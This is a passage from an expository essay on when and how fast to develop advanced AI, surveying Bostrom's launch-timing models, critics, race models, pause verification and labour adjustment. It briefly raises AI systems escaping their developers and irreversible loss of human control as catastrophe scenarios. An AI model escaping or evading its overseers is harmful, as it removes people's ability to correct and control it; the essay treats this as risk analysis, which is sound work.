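| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, researchers finish most of the work within a year or two, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay while safety barely improves. Long delays make sense only when progress falls between these extremes, and mostly when the initial risk is high.

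The top row is the most troubling, since it recommends accepting an even chance that everyone dies. McAleese's guess of a 50% risk that falls by one percentage point a year leads to the same recommendation. That guess favoured delay when the danger in waiting was a small risk of extinction. But with ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year, each year of waiting lowers a person's chance of survival by about 1.25 points, more than the one point gained from safer AI, so immediate launch is better. The recommendation follows from how Bostrom counts deaths and does not depend on optimism about AI.

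Bostrom tests several refinements, and most shift the timing only modestly. A 3% discount rate lengthens the wait in the 20% example from 3.2 to 3.7 years. A better life after the launch shortens delays, but only up to a point, because once that life is good enough, people care mainly about living to see it. Aversion to gambling with one's lifespan lengthens delays somewhat.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the 20% example, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost five years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch at once. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

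### Reaching the capability first and pausing afterwards

Bostrom divides the wait into two phases because safety progress is unlikely to be steady. In the first, nobody has built the system yet, so researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. The second begins when the system is ready but its developers have not deployed it widely. They can then examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their safety work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that.

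A year of waiting means the same number of ordinary deaths whether it comes before or after the system is built, so the wait should come when it reduces risk most. Suppose the launch risk is 30%, and a year's work lowers it by a twentieth before the system exists and by half afterwards. A year's delay then brings the risk to 28.5% if it comes early and 15% if it comes late. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system is ready, and in some it is also to hurry through the phase before that.

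Developers can also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, they do not know the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. They run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk r fails with probability r. These tests reliably catch only the most dangerous systems. If the risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, but a system with a 20% chance would pass all three 51% of the time, and a system with a 10% chance would do so 73% of the time. Even so, developers do better by responding to the results than by setting the length of the pause in advance, if they are willing to delay when a test fails.

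Bostrom's advice assumes that a finished but undeployed system adds little danger. He considers a world in which death rates double once the capability exists, which makes the best pause somewhat shorter. But if the system can escape from its developers or someone can steal it, much of the launch risk arrives before the launch, and waiting at that stage is no longer safe. His advice also requires that developers can stop at the right moment, although he thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead.

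### What the critics object to

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom leaves out future people. Bostrom acknowledges this openly and leaves the other perspective for later work. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability, because Bostrom can answer any critic by saying he only calculated what one view implies, while policymakers may take the results as advice. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first.

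Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he wouldn't endorse this standard all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible mixed view, and notes that governments spend far more on the living than on distant generations. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but little of the conclusion appears to survive in a mixed view. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the 20% example, this assumption extends the wait before launch from 3.2 years to about 11 and lowers the risk from 10% to below 2%.

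Häggström also thinks Bostrom substitutes well-being for what people want. He doubts that an average person offered a life of 1,000 years would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom discusses concern for others, and argues that grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only people alive now, and many people also want humanity to continue after them.

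Häggström's strongest objection is about consent, which Bostrom never mentions. A surgeon has to ask one patient, but this decision would affect eight billion people whose interests conflict, as Bostrom's own results for the old and the young show. Some of them would risk many healthy years so that others could be cured. Häggström grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

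Other critics question the model's list of outcomes, which includes no fate worse than death, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else permanently. In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of people who die, so a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each would also fall within his 97% threshold. Few people who might accept a 96% chance of everyone dying would accept that launch, even though the expected number of years is the same.

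Bostrom also considers long life without superintelligence as a special case. If people could foresee a treatment that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he calculates that waiting 50 years would do less harm than waiting ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, so his main results leave out this possibility, which would favour delay. He also does not model how anyone would impose a pause, and he draws no policy recommendation from the timing alone because a pause could go wrong in many ways.

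### Learning by waiting

Bostrom's main models assume that people know the danger and are reducing it. For many technologies, nobody knows whether there is a serious danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a technology in that situation. In their model, the new technology can spread to every sector and improves faster than the old one. With some probability it has a hidden flaw that will eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then won't be able to go back to the old one.

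In their example, there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it. The yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability of the flaw, from 20% at the start to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt it first, and adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60.

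In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, since a more capable tool does more harm in the wrong hands. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year value, or 1/(0.04 − 0.026). If it grows by 3.8%, the multiple is 500. Faster growth therefore makes a permanent loss far worse, and it makes a few years' delay matter less because so much of the benefit lies in the future.

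In the example, this result depends on 3.8% being so close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth can speed up adoption at first, and always does so in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The case for gradual adoption is more robust because it assumes only that society learns over time and that some adopters can't switch back.

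In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, so that a sector that should go last goes first. For example, AI-written disinformation on social media could harm democracy and still be profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax on the technology delays everyone but can't correct the order. A regulator who knows roughly where the harm would be greatest can let the safer sectors choose freely and bar the others from using the technology until a set date. In the model, some rule of this kind is always better than doing nothing. This approach is close to differential technological development, applied to uses of a single technology.

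### Learning by doing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's harms at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that their case for delay depends on this assumption. He calls it lab learning because it fits harms that researchers can find without releasing the technology, and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

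His model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Wider use in the first period makes it more likely that any harm shows up before the second. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, full use is worthwhile if the chance that the technology is harmful is below b/d, or 25%.

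If users can abandon the technology after discovering harm, the early use is also an experiment. Its expected value is b − μd + 0.9(1 − μ)b, where μ is the chance of harm, and this is positive up to about 39%. Society should then accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out. (The 2024 manuscript has a sign error in its general threshold, which would give 61% here, but the payoff formula itself is sound.)

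In Gans's model, when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by doing can either reduce or increase initial adoption. At a 20% chance of harm, people who could learn nothing would adopt the technology for every use, but if they can learn, it is better to start with about 69% of uses. At a 26% chance, they would reject the technology if they couldn't learn, but if they can, it is worth starting with about 47% of uses.

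| How people discover harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Learning favours faster adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for moderate pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No effect on early adoption | Slower for optimists, no effect for pessimists |

Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests work for drugs and building materials but reveal little about how a new social media algorithm changes people's behaviour over several years.

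Gans's case for early use, like Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct, does not apply to existential risk, because his model assumes that society survives the harm it discovers. Gans says he is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his objection to a general delay is a good one for those harms.

### A speed limit for a better-informed firm

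People learn about most technologies in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two and add a firm that may know more about the technology it is developing than its regulator does. The firm may also be more eager to go ahead, because it may keep much of the gain if things go well or bear only part of the damage if they go badly. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned and may not know how eager it is.

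Their answer is an adaptive speed limit: a maximum scale for the technology, which the regulator sets at each date and revises as public evidence comes in. The firm may go more slowly but not faster. The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

Their first theorem is that no tax, cap or other rule that depends on how the firm scales up guarantees society a better worst-case result than this speed limit, where the worst case covers whatever the firm has learned and however eager it is. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan. The harder part of the proof is showing that private knowledge never makes the result worse than that. Since the firm is at least as eager as society to expand, it holds back only when it has seen something worrying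 or expects to learn something valuable by waiting, and in those cases society also gains from the restraint.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem proves that, among the rules that offer the best guarantee at the start, the adaptive speed limit is the only one for which the regulator will never later find a replacement that is never worse and sometimes better. If a firm expects the regulator to replace a rule for this reason, it may change its behaviour to influence the next one. The proof requires a finite number of possible technology levels.

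Both theorems assume that the technology is either good or bad, that no one can scale it back, and that the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The model does not cover a firm that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it would pay for every accident but keep few of the benefits. It also does not cover a firm that evades the limit, or a second firm that races the first. A worst-case guarantee is also limited, since another rule might do better on average.

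The theorems also do not determine how strict the limit should be, which depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger and on how much it expects to learn. A regulator who sees little danger would set a limit that has little effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the result still holds if time also lets people make the technology safer, as long as the regulator includes this in its plan.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

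In a model by the economist Li Gan, the central unknown is how much that time improves safety. A regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling. To keep a rival from taking the lead, the regulator also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan asks whether the regulator can keep both promises.

The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Half of the hazard is state risk from running the current AI, and half is step risk from building a stronger one.

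Gan caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.0492 a month. Without safety research, the final AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times as high. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months in the central scenario, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, and the safety research takes 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes. If the research is only half as productive, it takes 34 months, and no policy can both complete it and meet the deadline. The break-even productivity is 17.2/30, or 57% of the assumed value. The actual threshold is higher because companies also need computing power to develop the AI.

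Gan then constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with 12.5% of its computers instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research. It reaches every stage exactly a year later than at full speed. Even at the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have had.

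The monthly ceiling alone guarantees much less than this. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would face a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The policy does better because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

Gan's results also challenge Bostrom's preference for a late pause. In the central scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause devoted to safety is at the beginning, when the current AI is fairly harmless and all of the danger lies ahead. Such a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Towards the end of the 18 months, a pause can raise the total risk, because waiting means living with an AI that is already dangerous.

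Starting a pause later is clearly better only if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Bostrom's argument depends on a burst of safety progress once the real system exists, while Gan's depends on early knowledge still applying to later systems. Evidence on how well safety methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next would help considerably in deciding when to pause.

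All of Gan's numbers rest on judgment rather than measurement. The 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from another of the group's judgments, that a system of regulation would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard per month to produce the improvement. The model therefore can't serve as evidence that a year's pause would work, because one of its inputs is a guess about the benefit of such a pause.

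Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the true figure could be far from the one Gan assumes. If it were zero, slowing capability research would increase the danger, because people would spend longer with each risky system. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Evidence that productivity is high would be useful even to someone who cared only about how much service customers lose. If the regulator could rule out productivity below Gan's value, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss would need 7.5 months of initial safety work instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%.

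## Whether rivals can hold to a slowdown, and how one can backfire

Gan's regulator allows only a year of delay because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Many people think that rivalry makes any slowdown unworkable. A dangerous technology usually has several possible developers, and a slowdown that binds only some of them lets the others get there first. A developer that breaks an agreement to slow down gets all the benefit of being first but bears only part of the added risk. Holding back seldom prevents a discovery, because somebody else is usually close behind. In 1922 Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. And a developer that wants to keep the agreement often can't tell whether the others are keeping it.

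A developer can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still develop at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that in January 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined, and that one of them thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, modelled international competition over advanced AI and concluded that incentives will probably keep favouring acceleration.

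### Why racers cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

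If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all choose a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety because a team's caution matters only if that team wins, and each new rival makes that less likely. But reducing safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a limit of 1, so two teams that know they are evenly matched take almost no precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

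| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill | Every team knows every skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 91% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams and extra enmity do the most harm when taking risks matters more than skill (a small μ). The highest figures also assume that e is 1, meaning a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone. Few scientists or officials hate their competitors that much, and the two-team rows show how much the risk falls when enmity is lower.

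*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

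The critical number of firms also determines whether rationing computing power makes AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous if there are more. A government that rations chips in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, a cautious public project or a firm's credible promise to go slowly help in some circumstances. The promise works because competitors slow down in response.

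Having a rival is dangerous in each of the models discussed here, but the models differ on whether more competitors always make things worse. In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) found that the danger arises only with at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. One possible reason is that each newcomer reduces everyone's chance of winning, while a disaster would be as bad as before. In his model, the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last.

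### When the danger falls on the racer too

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people gave up on restraint too easily. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that if someone may build a machine that could destroy humanity, trying to prevent its construction is at least worth considering, either alongside racing to build a safe one first or instead of it. Matuschak's notes on the essay, also titled *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, contrast the enormous ambition of people who build AI with the modest ambitions of those who might slow it. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) adds that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but the AI itself may win this one.

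Suppose two firms each value winning at 100, losing at 0, a disaster at −100, and shared, slower, safer development at 40. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one firm's expected payoff.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | The firm's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 40 | −10 |
| 10% | Race | 80 | 35 |
| 40% | Hold back | 40 | −40 |
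| 40% | Race | 20 | −10 |

At 10%, the firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so only outside enforcement could keep the two to an agreement. At 40%, it does better by holding back if its rival does too, so neither firm gains by cheating. The change comes at 30%, and above that level assuring each firm that its rival will hold back matters more than punishing cheating.

Assurance may still be hard to get. At 40%, as Dziuda says, a firm that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter a firm from moving first if everyone would suffer it alike, because it cancels out when the firm compares moving first with being beaten. That is right if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the firm does. But if the rival is holding back, the firm can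 prevent the catastrophe by holding back too, so the harm no longer cancels out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to stop for good. All the danger is step risk, so a firm that stops adds no more. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard outweighs the proportional gain in profit from pulling ahead of a rival that stands still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue.

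If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms discount the future by a tenth each period, and a race lasts about one period on average before disaster. The firms can then keep racing indefinitely only if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped, which is a very long delay if a period is a year.

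Distrust is the more serious obstacle. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, and that news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the other firm. By the formulas for the same example, both firms always race to disaster if each thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above 17%, a firm gains by stopping first. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop together or race to the end. These thresholds are low because racing is extremely dangerous in this example. If it were less dangerous, firms would need more trust to stop.

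Faster news about a rival can make matters worse. If news takes 15 months instead of two years, the lower threshold rises from 9% to 11%, because a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival stopped. Two firms with 10% trust in each other could stop together under the slower system but not the faster one. The upper threshold falls to 13%, so better detection helps firms that trust each other somewhat more.

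Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again at any time. The danger is now a state risk that exists whenever the most advanced technology is ahead of safety work, which progresses at its own steady rate. Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety work progresses half as fast as the technology can. Their formulas then give these results:

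| Yearly hazard while technology is ahead of safety | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The firms race |
| 5 to 10% | The firms race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing can last, but an all-out race cannot |

The firms in this model care only about profit and have no regulator, so restraint can come from self-interest alone. But they must believe the hazard is high. A firm that puts it at 2% will race whatever its rival does or promises. Better evidence of danger may therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection would.

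A firm can also build up a lead with systems it hasn't released. If the hazard is 6% a year and profits lose 15% of their value with each year of delay, pacing can continue as long as the lag between building a system and revealing it is no more than about two years. If the hazard is 5.2%, barely above the threshold, a lag of more than five months ends it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow companies' internal research.

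That suggestion can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' result that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. Inspectors could certify that a rival is keeping to a limit without revealing whether it is close behind.

### When one actor misjudges the danger

Restraint also fails under the unilateralist's curse, when a single developer wrongly thinks that going ahead is safe. If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of making that mistake, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead, even if none of them is greedy or malicious. To bring the group's risk down to 5%, each developer would have to cut its chance of error to 0.5%.

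Asking for a second opinion is easier. If nobody may proceed until another of the ten has independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 40% to about 9%. But careless actors may ignore the rule, and it gives little protection if all ten rely on the same flawed study.

A slowdown helps even if only some developers join, which supports Grace's side of the argument. If five of the ten actors give up the technology, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 40% to 23%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity is highest and no team knows any team's skill, going from ten teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 90% to 50%. But the first to drop out will probably be the most careful. If the five who leave each have a 1% chance of error and the five who stay each have a 9% chance, the departures lower the risk only from 41% to 38%. An agreement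 therefore has to attract some of the reckless developers to achieve much.

### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can check a limit most easily when the technology needs scarce materials or large plants, when few companies supply its essential parts, or when its use leaves visible traces. Nuclear weapons have most of these features. They need uranium or plutonium, the plants that produce these are hard to hide, and seismographs detect underground tests from far away. Atmospheric measurements can also expose a breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical that destroys ozone, were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Making a biological weapon takes little beyond what an ordinary laboratory has, which is one reason the treaty against such weapons has no system of inspections.

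Advanced AI is somewhere in between. Training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Gan notes that inspectors can detect and monitor computing power and distinguish training from ordinary use. Nobody can inspect a better algorithm in a researcher's head this way. Proposals to pace AI therefore differ greatly in what they require inspectors to see.

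| Rule | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
| Pause all research and only serve customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Reserve a minimum share for safety research | How the company classifies its computing, and what safety research it publishes |
| Do research only with older models | Which model the researchers use |
| Keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

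A ceiling on risk applies to what people care about, but nobody can measure the risk. A full pause is cruder but much easier to check, so an agreement between rivals who distrust each other will probably have to start with a pause.

Checking also gets harder over time, because better methods let people do the same work with fewer chips. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the requirement halves every year, it will take about 3,000 in five years. As the requirement falls, inspectors have to visit more places.

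### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some, such as a recession or longer exposure to other dangers, would result from the delay itself, while others could defeat the purpose of the pause.

If one country or developer halts alone, work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. This limits how long the halt remains useful, but doesn't make it pointless. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, a halt by the leader would stop the world's most advanced AI from improving for about a year. The rival would then take the lead, so the country that halted would need to use that year to achieve something. Bostrom finds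 a pause relatively attractive when a front-runner uses part of its lead to take precautions, since this needs no enforcement and ends once a competitor catches up.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. A pause that exempts national security pushes the work into military laboratories, where outsiders see less and there is more interest in weapons. Some countries may be tempted to cheat on an international agreement, and accusations of cheating may start a conflict. The best response is to include military projects in the pause and to control inputs, such as chips, that secret projects need as much as open ones. This works while the projects are too large to hide.

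Advocates of a pause may lose credibility if it comes too early and seems pointless, or if people ignore their warnings and nothing happens. Someone who put the danger at 10% expected nothing to happen nine times out of ten, so a quiet outcome is hardly evidence against them, but the public may still conclude they were wrong. Advocates can protect themselves by stating in advance what test result would justify a pause and what would end it. This won't prevent every political harm Bostrom mentions. A campaign can also radicalise some supporters, lead companies to unite in opposition, or produce rules that add paperwork and crowd out real safety work.

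Progress can also pile up during a pause if chips and algorithms keep improving. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples every year, so after a two-year halt it has 16 times as much as when it stopped. If it uses all of it at once, AI may leap ahead before anyone has experience with the systems in between. A regulator could avoid the leap by making companies resume at their old pace from where they stopped, but it would then have to keep limiting them long after the pause. If it let them rejoin the old trend within a year, their computing power would have to double every two months instead of every six. A pause would probably also reduce demand for chips, which would shrink the problem but not remove it.

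A short moratorium may become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time. The people in charge may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and so may each group that replaces them. An expiry date helps because somebody has to make the case for continuing, but it doesn't guarantee a short pause. If a pause runs for five years at a time and legislators have an 80% chance of renewing it each time, it lasts 25 years on average and has about an 11% chance of lasting more than 50. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single authority controlled the timing. A pause that rivals can easily evade is therefore unlikely to become permanent, and a critic who raises both objections should say which one applies to the proposal at hand.

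### Enforcement and liberty

Bostrom fears that strong enforcement of a pause could itself push the world towards totalitarian rule, especially under a global ban. But without tight enforcement, development would continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explores the extreme case. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and no treaty between governments would stop them. He argues that such a civilisation would need extremely effective preventive policing, and sketches a system where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings,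 and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He presents this as what survival might require after such a discovery, not as a policy for today, and recognises that a despot could abuse it.

Most of the people such a system flagged would be innocent. Suppose that 100 of the world's eight billion people are building a weapon, and that each year the system flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 builders and about eight million innocent people, or some 80,000 innocent people for each builder. The one builder it missed could still cause the catastrophe.

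A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Suppose surveillance lowers the risk of destruction from 0.5% a year to 0.1%. It reduces existential risk only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to the risk of permanent tyranny, and nobody can reliably estimate how much it would add. Even if surveillance does reduce existential risk, people lose their privacy and find it harder to dissent for as long as it continues, whether or not anyone ever builds the weapon.

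How much a limit on technology restricts liberty depends mainly on where inspectors have to look. They can visit enrichment plants or large data centres without intruding on private life, but to stop people from building weapons at home they would have to watch everyone. Bostrom warns that a pause on AI might hold only until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and enforcement would then have to move from data centres into homes. This is a strong reason to build defences while a technology still needs large facilities, because a society that can withstand a weapon has less need to monitor everyone who might make it.

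## How quickly workers and institutions adjust to new technology

Ogburn's cultural lag and much of the later case for slowing research rest on the premise that people and institutions adjust more slowly than technology changes. Some of the best measurements of adjustment concern American workers who faced the "China shock", a surge of Chinese imports after 2000. A cheaper import affects a worker much as a cheaper machine does, because either way customers stop paying for what the worker makes. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who have long studied the shock, presume that losing a job does equal damage whether the cause is trade or technology, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021).

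### Places recover before people do

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, estimate that Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million U.S. manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline. The loss was small for the country but heavy for towns that made furniture or textiles. By 2013 those towns had gained enough jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants to offset the losses, and employment then grew faster there than elsewhere. But their population grew even faster, so the share of people with a job remained depressed in 2019.

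Many of the new jobs went to immigrants and to people who had been under 18 in 2000. About two thirds of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Most of the original manufacturing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly and they became less likely to move away. Fewer young people took factory jobs, which accounts for 56% of the long-term decline in manufacturing employment.

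Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed the original manufacturing workers. By 2010, their employment rate was almost one percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure to imports (roughly the difference between a typical place and a hard-hit one). Most of that gap had closed by 2019. Workers who started out well paid had nearly caught up by then, but employment fell sharply among those in the lowest-paid third, mainly because fewer moved into well-paid jobs.

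Imports also lowered prices, but 6.3% of Americans lost real income on balance, according to the Stanford research brief *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*. Brookings reports that the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade had a "vanishingly small" effect on income per person in the exposed areas.

This is good evidence that adjustment can take a generation, but it does not by itself show that the same imports would have done less harm if they had arrived more slowly.

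### Why a gradual change can hurt less

Slower change gives people more time to retrain. Suppose a million workers lose their occupations and training programmes can take 100,000 people a year. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, each worker can start training immediately. If they are spread evenly over two years, workers wait four years on average.

A slower change also helps people who can't borrow. Suppose a displaced worker earns 60 this year and will earn 100 next year in a new occupation. A loan would let the worker spend about 80 in each year, but without one, an extra dollar is worth much more this year than next. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2, the worker would give up as much as 19 next year to have 10 more now.

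Firms can borrow, so they value money this year and money next year almost equally. Suppose automating more slowly would cost a firm 12 this year and raise the worker's pay by 10. If the worker paid the firm 15 next year, both would be better off at an interest rate of 5%. Nobody arranges such deals, so the firm automates at full speed.

Using a model of the American economy since 1980, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) conclude in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too quickly, even judged only by efficiency and not by who gains or loses. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy, a temporary tax on investment in automation, extends this to 22 years.

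In *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), Lehr and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion by giving weight to the losses of displaced workers. In their model, workers leave disrupted jobs at a constant rate, chosen to match the wage losses measured in earlier studies. The rate is only 2.7% a year for American workers in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators. At that rate, ignoring retirement, half of them would still be in the same jobs after about 26 years. For workers facing Chinese imports, the rate is 1.8% a year.

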